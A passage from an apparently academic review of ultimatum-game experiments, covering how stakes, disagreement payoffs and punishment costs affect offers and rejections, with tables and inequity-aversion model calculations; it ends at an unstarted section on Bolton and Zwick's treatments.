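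The Gusii's offers fit well with the idea that proposers calculate what responders will accept. As dictators, the Gusii most often gave 30 per cent. When the other person could refuse, they most often offered 40 per cent, just above the average minimum that responders would accept.

Among the Tsimane, responders refused almost nothing, as the standard theory predicts, but proposers offered 27 per cent, more than it predicts. Proposers gave nearly the same share when nobody could refuse, so fear of rejection can't explain much of what they offered.

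The Maragoli results are harder to explain under any theory. Proposers offered less to people who could refuse than to people who couldn't, and about half of the possible pairings left both players with nothing. The players may have misjudged one another, or the power to refuse may have changed what proposers thought they owed.

Some responders also turned down offers of half or more. Over a quarter of the Sursurunga and 16 per cent of the Hadza refused an even split, which nobody did in the other 13 societies. Refusals of offers above half were more widespread, occurring in nine of the 14 societies where the researchers recorded replies to such offers. These refusals had practical consequences among the Sursurunga, because a third of proposers there offered more than half.

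A money-maximising responder would accept all of these offers, and so would an inequity-averse responder in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Barr and colleagues instead used a model in which the dislike of inequality grows with the square of the gap between the two shares. For example, if a responder's utility is her share of the pie minus twice the squared gap, accepting 90 per cent leaves a gap of 0.8 and gives her 0.9 − 2 × 0.8² = −0.38, so she rejects and gets zero. She accepts only offers between about 31 and 82 per cent. As a dictator, she would give away about 44 per cent.

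The model implies that people should refuse very high offers mainly in societies where dictators give a lot, and Barr and colleagues found this pattern. It also implies that more generous societies should refuse a wider range of low offers, but the averages showed no apparent relationship between the two. In the dictator game, the Tsimane and the Hadza gave away the same share, yet the Hadza's average minimum acceptable offer was more than three times the Tsimane's.

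## Raising the sum at stake in Slovakia and India

In most ultimatum experiments, refusing a low offer costs very little. A responder who turns down a fifth of $10 gives up $2. She might well accept a fifth if it were worth a month's pay. The simplest way to test this is to increase the sum being divided, which makes every share more expensive to refuse without changing the rules.

### What a larger pie changes

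With a larger pie, a responder loses more money by refusing a given share, but each dollar she gives up still costs the proposer the same amount. Neither standard prediction depends on the size of the pie. A money-maximising responder accepts every positive offer at any stake. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a larger pie increases the responder's gain from accepting and her dislike of being behind by the same factor, so her minimum acceptable share stays the same. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 should therefore also refuse $2 million out of $10 million.

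Cameron's *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999) describes two theories in which the stakes matter. Matthew Rabin's model of fairness implies that nobody rejects a small share once the sum being divided is large enough. Lester Telser argued from the law of demand that someone who would give up a penny for the sake of fairness might not give up $1,000. Telser's argument depends on the total sum the responder forgoes. A responder who considered only the price of each dollar taken from the proposer would treat a given percentage offer the same way at every stake.

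Raising the stakes makes a responder more willing to accept a small share only if her resentment grows more slowly than the money. Suppose that accepting a fifth of any sum bothers her as much as losing $5. She refuses $2 out of $10 but accepts $20 out of $100. If her resentment grew tenfold along with the sum, she would refuse both.

### Early comparisons up to $100

The first experiments found little sign that raising the sum changed behavior. In 1991, Alvin Roth and three colleagues compared sums of $10 and $30 and found no important difference. *On expectations and the monetary stakes in ultimatum games* (Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, 1996) compared 50 pairs dividing $100 with 48 pairs dividing $10. Neither offers nor rejection rates differed significantly.

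There were very few rejections, however. Among pairs whose proposer was chosen at random, responders rejected 3 of 24 offers at $10 and 5 of 27 at $100. Cameron wrote that Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that rejections became rarer as the stakes rose. Cameron objected that this conclusion depended on a single rejection and ignored what the proposers had offered.

Paul Straub and Keith Murnighan asked responders for their minimum acceptable offers in 1995. The average was about 20 per cent of the pie for every pie from $10 to $100, and it fell only for imaginary pies of $1,000 and $1 million. But each player had only a small chance of being paid for any one game, so even with a $100 pie, refusing an offer cost much less on average than the amount offered.

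Cameron wanted large, real stakes, and ran the experiment in 1994 with students at Gadjah Mada University in Indonesia, where a research budget went further. The largest sum to be divided, 200,000 rupiah, was worth about $100, or three times what the average participant spent in a month. Each student played two rounds in the same role with different partners. The first round was always for 5,000 rupiah, and students learned the sum for the second only when the second round began. One group played for 5,000 rupiah again so that Cameron could separate the effect of higher stakes from that of experience.

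| Pie in round two | Average offer, round one | Average offer, round two | Accepted, round one | Accepted, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rupiah | 47 per cent | 40 per cent | 77 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 40,000 rupiah | 43 per cent | 45 per cent | 85 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 200,000 rupiah | 38 per cent | 42 per cent | 79 per cent | 90 per cent |

Acceptance rose in the two groups whose pie grew, but the average offer rose too, so responders may have accepted more often only because the offers were better. Cameron therefore estimated the chance that a responder would accept a given share of the pie. In the second round, that chance was about 15 percentage points higher in the 40,000-rupiah group, and 17 points higher in the 200,000-rupiah group, than in the group that stayed at 5,000.

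These are large differences, but the evidence for them is weak. Cameron used one-tailed tests, which check for a change in only one direction, and got p-values of 0.063 and 0.045. A joint test of all three groups showed no significant difference. In an earlier working paper, Cameron wrote that responders seemed just as willing to reject a given share at high stakes as at low ones, but in the version published in 1999 Cameron concluded that they became more willing to accept as the stakes rose.

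Some students still refused large sums. One turned down 41,000 rupiah, about a fifth of the largest pie. Cameron calculated from the student's questionnaire answers that he spent roughly that much in a month.

A fourth group played for imaginary money. In the first round, with a nominal pie of 5,000 rupiah, its responders were 26 percentage points more likely to reject a given share than students playing for the same amount in cash. Rejecting an offer cost the fourth group nothing, so this comparison also suggests that the cost of rejection matters, at least when it rises from nothing to a small sum.

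### Ten rounds in Slovakia

The offers that responders refuse are low ones, which proposers seldom make, so an experiment in which each pair plays once yields very few decisions that the stakes could change. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, therefore had each subject play ten times.

The experiment, run in the Slovak Republic in 1994, had pairs of subjects divide 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours of wages. Each subject played for only one stake and kept the same role throughout, but met a new anonymous partner in every round. There were 24 pairs at the lowest stake, 33 at the middle one and 25 at the highest, which gave 820 offers in all.

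Responders rejected 17 per cent of all offers at 60 crowns, 12 per cent at 300 and 9 per cent at 1,500. Offers of half or more hardly affect the comparison, because responders almost always accepted them. The table covers the offers below half:

| Offer, as a share of the pie | Rejected at 60 crowns | Rejected at 300 crowns | Rejected at 1,500 crowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 49.5 per cent | 5 of 52 (10%) | 4 of 75 (5%) | 0 of 15 |
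| 40 to 44.5 per cent | 14 of 59 (24%) | 9 of 72 (13%) | 4 of 81 (5%) |
| 35 to 39.5 per cent | 11 of 27 (41%) | 3 of 31 (10%) | 0 of 13 |
| Below 35 per cent | 10 of 18 (56%) | 22 of 59 (37%) | 17 of 46 (37%) |
| All offers below half | 40 of 156 (26%) | 38 of 237 (16%) | 21 of 155 (14%) |

The clearest change is in offers of 35 to 39.5 per cent. Responders refused two in five of these when the pie was worth a few hours' work and none when it was worth more than a week's. Below 35 per cent, the rejection rate looks the same at 300 and 1,500 crowns, but the offers at 1,500 tended to be lower. Of those 46 offers, 20 were for less than a quarter of the pie, compared with 11 of the 59 at 300.

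Slonim and Roth then estimated how the chance of rejection depended on the stake, holding constant the share offered and how often the same responder rejected other offers. Both higher stakes significantly reduced the chance of rejection. At 1,500 crowns, the odds of rejection were a little over a quarter of those at 60 crowns.

The estimates also show that the stakes matter most for offers that are low but not tiny. For an offer of 25 per cent of the pie, the predicted rejection rate falls from 78 per cent at the lowest stake to 33 per cent at the highest. For an offer of 45 per cent, it falls only from 9 per cent to 1.5 per cent, because few people refuse such an offer at any stake. Nearly everyone is predicted to refuse an offer of 5 per cent at both stakes, although almost nobody offered so little.

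Even at the highest stake, responders rejected 9 of the 16 offers between 20 and 24.5 per cent, giving up at least 300 crowns each time, or more than 12 hours' wages. Three people each rejected one offer of 40 per cent, giving up 600 crowns, or about 25 hours' wages.

### Why one round was too few

Slonim and Roth would have agreed with the earlier studies if they had stopped after the first round. In that round, responders rejected 3 of 14 offers below half at 60 crowns, 1 of 20 at 300 and 4 of 15 at 1,500. None of the differences was significant, and the highest stake had the highest rejection rate. But no proposer at 60 crowns offered less than 30 per cent, while five did at the higher stakes, and responders rejected four of those five offers.

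Slonim and Roth tested whether responders at high stakes gradually became more willing to accept, and found that the difference in acceptance between high and low stakes stayed about the same throughout. The effect was probably there from the start, but the early rounds had too few decisions to reveal it.

To check, they created 500 artificial sets of results in which the stakes had the estimated effect, and applied their usual tests to each. The tests detected the difference between low and high stakes less than 5 per cent of the time using only the first round, and every time using all ten. A single round would therefore almost always give a null result, whether or not responders cared about the stakes.

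The number of offers needed to detect an effect of stakes depends on the size of the offers. Suppose the true rejection rates are the ones Slonim and Roth predicted for 60 and 1,500 crowns. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference requires about 125 offers at each stake if every offer is 45 per cent of the pie, but only about 16 if every offer is 25 per cent. In Slovakia, more than three quarters of all offers were for at least 40 per cent. Hoffman and colleagues had only about 50 pairs at each stake, split between two ways of choosing the proposer, so their result provides very little evidence about low offers.

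Pooling rounds has a drawback, because the 820 decisions came from only 82 responders, and someone who rejects one offer is likely to reject another. Slonim and Roth adjust for each responder's other rejections, but this corrects for the drawback only approximately. Counting responders instead of decisions gives a weaker result. At 60 crowns, 15 of 24 responders rejected at least one offer, compared with 11 of 25 at 1,500, a difference that could easily be chance.

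### A year's income in India

The other solution is to get proposers to make more low offers. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, did this in villages in northeast India by nudging proposers towards unequal splits, because they expected too few otherwise. They also used far larger stakes than anyone before them.

The four pies were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, or roughly $0.41 to $410. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, put a day's wage there at about 100 rupees, so the smallest pie was worth about a fifth of a day's pay and the largest about 200 days' pay.

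The main finding was that responders rejected offers of the same share less often when the stakes were high. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), an outline of the experiment, gives the results for the two largest sums. At 2,000 rupees, about a month's income, responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers. At 20,000 rupees, about a year's income, they rejected one of 24 offers.

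Proposers offered a smaller share each time the pie grew, although the amount in rupees went up. Responders at the highest stake rejected offers less often even though their shares were lower on average. In Indonesia, better offers at high stakes could have accounted for some of the extra acceptances, but in India the smaller shares would have made rejection more likely. The raw rejection rates therefore probably understate how much more willing the villagers were to accept a given share at higher stakes.

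The nudge could also have affected responders. If they knew about it, they may have found low offers less insulting than usual and refused them less often. The Indian rejection rates would then be a poor guide to ordinary ultimatum games. But if the nudge was the same at both stakes, it would not by itself explain why responders refused so much less often at 20,000 rupees than at 2,000.

The small number of games at the highest stake is a bigger limitation. One villager rejected an offer in 24 games, a rate of about 4 per cent, but a true rate as high as 21 per cent could plausibly have produced that result. The data support the claim that rejections become much rarer when a year's income is at stake, but not that they disappear.

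### Why offers hardly change

If responders accept low shares more readily at high stakes, a proposer who wants only money should offer less. In the Slovak experiment, proposers dividing 60 crowns did best by offering half, which nearly always earned them the other half. Offers of 40 to 44.5 per cent earned them only about 44 per cent of the pie on average, because responders refused so many. At 1,500 crowns, offers of 35 to 39.5 per cent earned about 63 per cent of the pie, and offers of 30 to 34.5 per cent earned about 60. The last two figures come from only 13 and 18 offers, so the best offer at that stake is uncertain, but it was clearly below half.

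Proposers do not seem to anticipate this. In the first Slovak round, average offers were 45, 46 and 42 per cent at the three stakes, with no significant difference. Offers at the higher stakes gradually fell, however, as proposers gained experience. In Indonesia, offers became slightly more generous, if they changed at all, when the sum grew.

Larney and colleagues combined the experiments that varied the stakes with real money, and found the same lack of response. They measured each effect as the average offer at low stakes minus the average at high stakes, divided by the standard deviation of offers. Across 13 comparisons from the ultimatum game, the effect was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14. In the typical ultimatum study, the high-stakes pie was $100, ten times the low-stakes pie, and studies with a wider range of stakes did not find noticeably larger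 effects. The Indian experiment had one of the larger effects, at 0.27, but its confidence interval still included zero.

Larney and colleagues analyze only what proposers offer, and they point out that high stakes may still make responders less willing to reject. They don't claim that the stakes are irrelevant in the ultimatum game, although people sometimes cite such results as evidence that they are.

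Fear of losing the money could explain why the two players react differently to higher stakes. A responder chooses between a certain sum and nothing, while a proposer who lowers his offer risks losing everything. If he dislikes large risks more than small ones, a bigger pie gives him a reason to be careful. Cameron suggested this explanation for the Indonesian offers.

The dictator game offers a partial test, because the recipient cannot refuse. In 18 comparisons, Larney and colleagues found that dictators gave a slightly smaller share at higher stakes (effect 0.145, interval 0.02 to 0.27), as one would expect if the risk of rejection was holding offers up in the ultimatum game. However, the difference between the two games was not significant, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

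### How much a responder must forgo

The experiments can be compared by how much a responder would lose by refusing a fifth of the pie. However, the rejection rates below cover different ranges of offers, and only the Slovak rate is limited to offers of about a fifth.

| Pie | Cost of refusing a fifth | Observed rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 1,500 crowns | 12.5 hours' wages | 9 of 16 offers between 20 and 24.5 per cent |
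| India, 2,000 rupees | about 4 days' wages | more than a quarter of all offers |
| Indonesia, 200,000 rupiah | about 18 days' spending | about a tenth of all offers |
| India, 20,000 rupees | about 40 days' wages | 1 of 24 offers |

Responders still often refused low shares when refusing cost them a day or two's pay, and probably when it cost several days' pay. Refusals became rare when the amount given up was between a few days' and a few weeks' income. The Indonesian figure doesn't narrow this range much, because the average offer there was 42 per cent, so most responders had little reason to refuse. The evidence for the upper end comes almost entirely from the 24 games in India.

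Responders in those 24 games behaved almost as the money-maximising prediction says they should, which gives it some support. But the theory also predicts that responders will accept a day's wages, and more than half of the Slovak responders who received such an offer at the highest stake rejected it. Linear inequity aversion allows for these rejections, but it wrongly implies that the same people would reject the same share of a fortune.

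Both findings would fit a responder whose resentment grows more slowly than the money, or one who sometimes refuses by mistake and takes more care when a mistake costs more. Raising the stakes cannot separate these explanations, because a larger sum increases both players' losses from a rejection in the same proportion.

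## Changing what each player keeps after a rejection

Changing the disagreement payoffs can alter one player's loss from a rejection without altering the other's, which enlarging the pie cannot do. After a rejection, the experimenter can pay the players fixed sums or let them keep a fraction of their proposed shares.

### Fixed payments after a rejection

If the responder receives a fixed payment after a rejection, rejecting costs her less, while a fixed payment to the proposer limits how much he loses when she rejects. A money-maximising responder considers only her own payment, so the least she will accept is that amount or one coin more.

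In *Bargaining Impasse* (2005), Kohnz reports an experiment run with Heike Hennig-Schmidt in Bonn. Forty pairs of participants divided a pie of 22 tokens, each worth 60 euro cents. The proposer chose an offer while the responder stated the minimum she would accept. They did this for eleven combinations of payments after a rejection, and neither player learned the other's choices during the experiment. Only one combination was paid out, so giving up a token cost about five cents on average.

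The responder usually had the larger payment in half of the pairs, and in the other half the proposer did. The table shows five combinations from each group, in tokens. It compares the average stated minimum with the predictions for a money-maximising responder and for an inequity-averse responder with an α of 1 and a β of zero. The rejection rate comes from matching every offer with every minimum in the same group.

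| Payment to proposer | Payment to responder | Predicted minimum, money only | Predicted minimum, α = 1 | Stated minimum | Offer | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.33 | 9.85 | 8.10 | 37% |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8.67 | 10.95 | 9.70 | 43% |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 10.00 | 11.60 | 11.45 | 46% |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12.00 | 12.85 | 13.10 | 41% |
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16.00 | 15.95 | 15.80 | 44% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.33 | 10.55 | 10.10 | 23% |
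| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 8.35 | 6.80 | 54% |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.67 | 8.50 | 6.55 | 62% |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.45 | 4.20 | 68% |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 57% |

With no payments after a rejection, responders demanded about 10 tokens. When a rejection paid them 8 tokens, they demanded 3.60 more than that, and when it paid them 16, they demanded no more than 16. The money-maximising prediction is therefore accurate at the largest payment. There, any offer worth accepting puts the responder far ahead of the proposer, so she has no reason to resent it.

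The lower half of the table is a harder test, because the responder's own loss from refusing a given offer is the same throughout. Responders still halved their minimum acceptable offer as the proposer's payment after a rejection rose from zero to 16 tokens. With a higher payment, a refusal takes less from the proposer and leaves the responder further behind him, and both effects make an inequity-averse responder more willing to accept. With an α of 1, her minimum should fall by 5.33 tokens, and the average fell by 5.40. The close match is partly luck, since responders surely differ in α and the stated minimums are all more than two tokens above the predicted ones.

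Responders elsewhere did not all react this way. Kohnz describes an experiment by Buchan, Croson and Johnson, published in 2004, in which the proposer received either nothing or a fifth of the pie after a rejection. When the proposer received the fifth, American responders lowered their average minimum acceptable offer from 38 to 33 per cent, while Japanese responders raised theirs from 39 to 44 per cent.

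In Bonn, responders also reacted little when both players received 6 tokens after a rejection. Refusing an offer of 9 then cost the responder 3 tokens instead of 9, yet the average minimum offer responders would accept was 10.35 in one group and 10.00 in the other, about the same as without the payments. The minimum had little room to rise, because an even split was only 11.

Rejections became much more common when the proposer had a payment, because proposers cut their offers by more than responders cut their minimums. Kohnz notes that neither self-interest nor ordinary inequity aversion predicts this increase, and suggests that players with unequal payments disagree about what is fair. However, a payment also gives the proposer a simpler reason to take risks. If the responder refuses an offer of 7 tokens, the proposer loses 15 tokens without a payment but only 3 with a payment of 12. With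 that payment, he would prefer a rejection to an equal split.

If this simpler reason matters, rejections should rise less when only the responder has a payment, because the proposer then still loses everything. The raw rejection rates in that group ranged from 25 to 46 per cent without a clear trend, but Kohnz found that payments to the responder increased rejections after adjusting for the order of the decisions. The baseline for this comparison was unstable, because when the group met the case without payments late in the session rather than early, proposers offered about three tokens less and responders demanded almost two more.

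A fixed payment can also change who is ahead without changing how much each player loses from a rejection. In 2001 Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher ran a mini-ultimatum game, in which the proposer chooses between only two splits. In one version he could keep 8 and offer 2, and a rejection left both players with nothing. In another he could keep 8 and offer 12, and a rejection left him with nothing and the responder with 10. In both versions, rejecting the offer cost the responder 2 and the proposer 8, a price of 0.25 for each unit the proposer lost.

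According to Kohnz, 56 per cent of responders refused the offer of 2, but only 24 per cent refused the offer of 12. Neither the cost of rejecting nor the price of punishment can explain the difference. Most responders who refused the 2 must have cared about having less than the proposer, or about something that goes with it.

The 24 per cent are hard to explain by inequity aversion, because a responder with 12 is already ahead and refusing increases her lead. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher thought these responders were spiteful. Kohnz suggests that a responder might instead think she should receive her 10 plus half of the remaining 10, which makes 15. An offer of 12 would then look unfair to her. Proposers in the same version could also offer 15, which only 4 per cent of responders refused.

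### Disagreement about the fair division

If the players would receive unequal payments after a rejection, there are at least two natural alternatives to an even split. They could split the difference, taking their payments first and sharing the rest equally, or divide the whole pie in proportion to their payments. Suppose the pie is $10 and a rejection would leave the proposer with $1 and the responder with $4. An even split gives the responder $5, splitting the difference gives her $6.50, and a proportional split gives her $8.

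Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2013), in *Self-Serving Use of Equity Rules in Bargaining with Asymmetric Outside Options*, found that these three rules could explain only 43 per cent of the offers in their experiment, and some of those offers would match one of the rules by chance. Proposers tended to follow whichever rule gave them the most, and responders behaved similarly, so many negotiations failed. In the example, he would offer $5 while she might hold out for $8.

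Pairs divided 240 Taler, worth €14.40, and the treatments raised the payment one player received after a rejection to 90 or 150. Players demanded more as their own payment rose, and rejections became more likely when the two payments were far apart. Proposers offered an even split significantly less often than in the baseline when either player's payment was 150. Responders gave up the even split less readily than proposers did. The share of responders who named exactly half as their minimum did not change significantly in any treatment, though the change was close to significant when the proposer's payment was 150.

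Knez and Camerer had already reported self-serving views of fairness in 1995. Their players bargained over $10, and after a rejection the proposer received $3 and the responder either $2 or $4. According to Kohnz, when the responder's payment rose from $2 to $4, her average minimum acceptable offer rose from $4.27 to $4.96, and the average offer rose from $3.80 to $4.25. A money-maximising responder's minimum would have risen from $2 to $4. Between 45 and 48 per cent of offers were rejected, an unusually high rate that Knez and Camerer attributed to players disagreeing about what was fair, each in their own favour.

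Fischer drew a similar conclusion from the responders whose selfishness could not be explained by inequity aversion. The experiment also tested Bolton and Ockenfels's model, in which a player cares about her own money and her share of the total the two players receive. That model explained these responders' selfishness no better.

Players may bargain hard because of what they think is fair, or they may use fairness afterwards as an excuse for bargaining hard. Lois and Riedl (2022) tried to find out which in *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions*. Participants in Britain played online for a pie of 100 units, which they had earned by counting zeros in tables of numbers. After a rejection, either both players received 35 units, or one received 60 and the other 10.

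Responders who would keep 60 units after a rejection demanded about 6 units more than those who would keep 35 in one experiment, and about 7 more in another. Responders with 10 demanded about 13 and 8 units less than those with 35. Money-maximising responders would have changed their demands by 25 units in each case. Proposers with 60 claimed 9 and 6 units more for themselves than those with 35, but proposers with 10 did not claim significantly less.

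After bargaining, the players said which division they thought was fair. Those with 60 claimed more for themselves than those with 35. Those with 10 generally still thought a nearly even split was fair, even though the responders among them were willing to accept less. The exception was responders who got the low payment because of their performance in an earlier task, who also said they deserved less.

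In another experiment, a computer made the offers and set the minimums, copying what people in the same position had chosen. Lois and Riedl then no longer found that the payments influenced views of fairness through the bargaining choices. This suggests that people partly adjust their views of fairness to justify a bargain they made themselves. If so, Knez and Camerer's players may have disagreed about fairness because they bargained hard, which would make the disagreement a weaker explanation for their rejections.

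### Shrinking both shares equally

A fixed payment changes the price of punishment, because it reduces one player's loss more than the other's. *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (Suleiman, 1996) avoids this by multiplying both proposed shares by a number δ between zero and one after a rejection. The game is the classic one when δ is zero, while at δ = 1 a rejection changes nothing, so the proposer is in effect a dictator.

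For an offer x from a pie of 1, a refusal costs the responder (1 − δ)x and the proposer (1 − δ)(1 − x), so the price of punishment stays at x/(1 − x). For an offer of $2 from a $10 pie:

| δ | Responder keeps after rejecting | Responder loses | Proposer keeps | Proposer loses | Price of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $2.00 | $0 | $8.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | 0.25 |
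| 0.9 | $1.80 | $0.20 | $7.20 | $0.80 | 0.25 |

A money-maximising responder still accepts every positive offer when δ is below one, because refusing costs her money, even if only a few cents. The subgame-perfect prediction therefore does not change.

Inequity aversion doesn't predict any change in her minimum either. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, refusing multiplies both her money and the gap between the players by δ, so it gives her δ times the utility of accepting. Because refusing brings her utility closer to zero, she refuses only when accepting would give her negative utility. Her minimum is the offer at which accepting gives her zero utility, which is still α/(1 + 2α) for any δ below one.

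By contrast, Bolton and Ockenfels's model predicts that the responder will accept every positive offer as soon as δ is above zero, because refusing no longer improves her relative position. If she refuses $2 when δ is 0.5, she receives $1 and the proposer receives $4. She has less money than if she had accepted, and her share of the total is still 20 per cent.

Suleiman found that proposers and responders systematically changed both their choices and their beliefs as δ changed. Neither Fehr and Schmidt's model nor the money-maximising one easily explains the responders' changes, because changing δ affects neither the fairness of a given offer nor the price of punishment. Responders may have reacted to the amount they would lose or to the amount they could take from the proposer. The design can't separate these explanations, because the two amounts shrink together.

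Suleiman mainly wanted to know whether proposers offer so much out of fairness or out of fear of rejection. A proposer who offers half because he thinks it is fair should ignore δ, but one who fears rejection has less to lose when δ is higher. With a δ of 0.75, a proposer who offers $2 gets $8 if the responder accepts and $6 if she refuses, both more than the $5 he would get from an even split. Offers did vary with δ, so a fixed taste for fair division can't fully explain them.

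### Shrinking the shares unequally

In *What limits escalation?*, Fellner and Güth (2003) made one player's loss from a rejection rise as the other's fell. After a rejection, the proposer keeps a fraction λ of his proposed share, 1 − x, and the responder keeps a fraction 1 − λ of hers, x. She loses λx and he loses (1 − λ)(1 − x). The price of punishment is the ratio of these losses, λx/((1 − λ)(1 − x)), and Fellner and Güth call the inverse of this ratio "threat power". The table shows the losses for an offer of 20 per cent of a $10 pie.

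| λ | Responder loses | Proposer loses | Price of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $8.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | $0.50 | $6.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | $1.00 | $4.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | $1.50 | $2.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | $1.80 | $0.80 | 2.25 |
| 1 | $2.00 | $0 | no punishment possible |

In the top row of the table, the responder can leave the proposer with nothing without losing any money herself. The bottom row is the impunity game, in which refusing lowers only her own payoff. A money-maximising responder accepts every positive offer as long as λ is above zero. When λ is zero, she receives the same amount whether she accepts or refuses, so the theory doesn't predict her choice.

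An inequity-averse responder should accept much smaller offers as λ rises above one half. When λ is at least one half, her minimum acceptable offer is α(1 − λ)/(α + λ). If α is 1, this is 33 per cent of the pie when λ is 0.5, as in the classic game, 14 per cent when λ is 0.75, and 5 per cent when λ is 0.9. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70 per cent of responders would refuse an offer of 20 per cent when λ is 0.5, 10 per cent would refuse it at 0.75, and nobody would at 0.9.

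Fellner and Güth found that responders adjusted to their threat power but punished greedy offers heavily whatever it cost them. The adjustment counts against the idea that responders ignore cost entirely, though the heavy punishment suggests that they are less sensitive to cost than Fehr and Schmidt's figures imply.

It is also evidence against Bolton and Ockenfels's explanation. If λ is 0.75 and a responder refuses $2, she ends up with $0.50 and the proposer with $6. She has less money, and her share of the total has fallen from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. Fehr and Schmidt's model can explain such a refusal only if she is extremely averse to being behind, because refusing narrows the gap only from $6 to $5.50. A responder who wants to punish the proposer for being greedy could refuse without caring how the final payoffs compare.

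Proposers offered less when λ was high. They may have expected responders to accept low offers more often, but they also had less to lose if an offer was rejected. At a λ of 0.75, a proposer who offers $2 earns more than he would from an equal split, even if the responder rejects the offer, just as in Suleiman's game.

Offers are lower when λ is high, so the overall rejection rate could stay high even if responders had become much more willing to accept any given offer. Changes in how often responders reject the same offer are also hard to interpret, because a higher λ increases the responder's loss from a rejection and reduces the proposer's, and either effect could be responsible.

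### Destroying one's own money

In the power-to-take game, which Bosman and van Winden introduced in 2002, the responder decides how much a rejection destroys, whereas the experimenter decides this in the previous games. Both players start with their own money. The proposer announces what fraction t of the responder's money he will take, and she can then destroy any fraction d of it before he takes his part. She keeps (1 − t)(1 − d) of her original money, and he gains t(1 − d) of it.

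Destroying some of the money reduces what both players get from it by the same proportion, as a rejection does in Suleiman's game. If the proposer takes a share t, the price of punishment is (1 − t)/t. When he takes 80 per cent, the responder gives up 20 cents for every 80 cents he loses, a price of 0.25, which is the same as for rejecting a 20 per cent offer in the classic ultimatum game. If he takes everything, she can destroy it at no cost to herself. A money-maximising responder destroys nothing as long as he leaves her something, so a money-maximising proposer takes all or nearly all of the money.

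The game differs from the ultimatum game in two other ways. The money belongs to the responder at the start, which may make a low share feel more like a theft than a stingy offer. The proposer also has money of his own that she cannot reduce, so he always ends up with something.

In *Deterring Exploitation*, Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira (2024) changed the second of these features. Each of 328 students in Osaka earned 1,000 yen by counting digits, then played the game once. In the standard version, a responder could destroy only her own money. In a version with free retaliation, she could instead destroy any part of the proposer's original 1,000 yen at no cost to herself. Two further versions also let the proposer give money to the responder instead of taking it.

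| Version | Average share taken | Destroyed own money | Destroyed proposer's money | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54% | 6 of 43 | not allowed | 1,449 yen |
| Giving allowed | 61% | 15 of 40 | not allowed | 1,388 yen |
| Free retaliation | 59% | 2 of 41 | 28 of 41 | 951 yen |
| Giving allowed and free retaliation | 36% | 4 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 954 yen |

The averages in the second column count gifts as negative amounts taken.

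Only 14 per cent of responders punished in the standard version, compared with 73 per cent when they could also retaliate for free. The reported averages imply that the six who punished in the standard version each gave up only about 38 yen to reduce the proposer's earnings by about 630 yen, or 0.06 yen for each yen the proposer lost. They had little to lose because the proposer was about to take nearly everything.

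Many more people therefore seem to want to punish than are willing to pay for it. But free retaliation also lets a responder do more damage, because she can reduce payoffs that she otherwise couldn't, and this may account for part of the increase in punishment. A cleaner comparison would hold the possible damage constant and change only the responder's cost.

When retaliation was costly, responders destroyed their own money more often if the proposer could have given them something, although proposers did not take significantly more. For any given amount taken, destroying the money cost responders the same whether or not the proposer could have given, so they probably retaliated more often because taking looked worse when giving was possible.

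Drouvelis and colleagues also measured each student's α and β beforehand, using separate choices between payments to the student and to someone else. Once they controlled for how much the proposer had taken, neither measure predicted how much damage a responder did to the proposer. This result, like the study by Blanco and colleagues, makes it doubtful that a single dislike of inequality explains the same person's behaviour in different games.

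Proposers did not take significantly less when responders could retaliate for free, even though they ended up, on average, with less than the 1,000 yen they started with. They took less only when they could also give. Drouvelis and colleagues suggest that proposers expect harsh retaliation only if they take money when they could have given some. If proposers did expect this, they were wrong, because for a given amount taken, responders with free retaliation did about as much damage to proposers who could not give as to those who could.

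## Rejections that cost the responder and leave the proposer untouched

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer loses it, but the proposer keeps the share he proposed for himself. If he offers $2 from a $10 pie and she refuses, she gets nothing, as in the classic game, but he still gets $8.

Comparing the two games can therefore separate explanations that raising the stakes could not. If responders refuse low offers by mistake, they should refuse $2 equally often in both games, because they lose $2 either way. If they refuse in order to take money from the proposer, they should stop refusing in the game where the proposer keeps the money regardless.

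### Why both kinds of responder should accept

A money-maximising responder still accepts every positive offer. The proposer keeps his share whether or not she accepts, so her plan to refuse anything under $5 no longer deters him, and if he wants only money he offers nothing. An even split is therefore no longer a Nash equilibrium outcome, whereas in the classic game it remains one however large a cost is added to rejecting.

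An inequity-averse responder has even more reason to accept. Suppose her α is 1 in Fehr and Schmidt's model and she is offered $2. If she accepts, she is $6 behind, and her utility is 2 − 6 = −4. If she refuses, she has nothing and is $8 behind, so her utility is −8. For any offer x below half of a pie of 1, accepting beats refusing by

x − α(1 − 2x) + α(1 − x) = (1 + α)x,

which is positive for every positive offer. Unlike in the classic game, a higher α increases what she gains by accepting, because refusing would only put her further behind. She also accepts offers of half or more, since β is below 1.

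Bolton and Ockenfels's model also predicts that the responder will accept, because refusing cuts both her money and her share of the total to zero. The impunity game therefore cannot show which of these models is right, but frequent refusals would be evidence against all of them.

### Bolton and Zwick's three treatments

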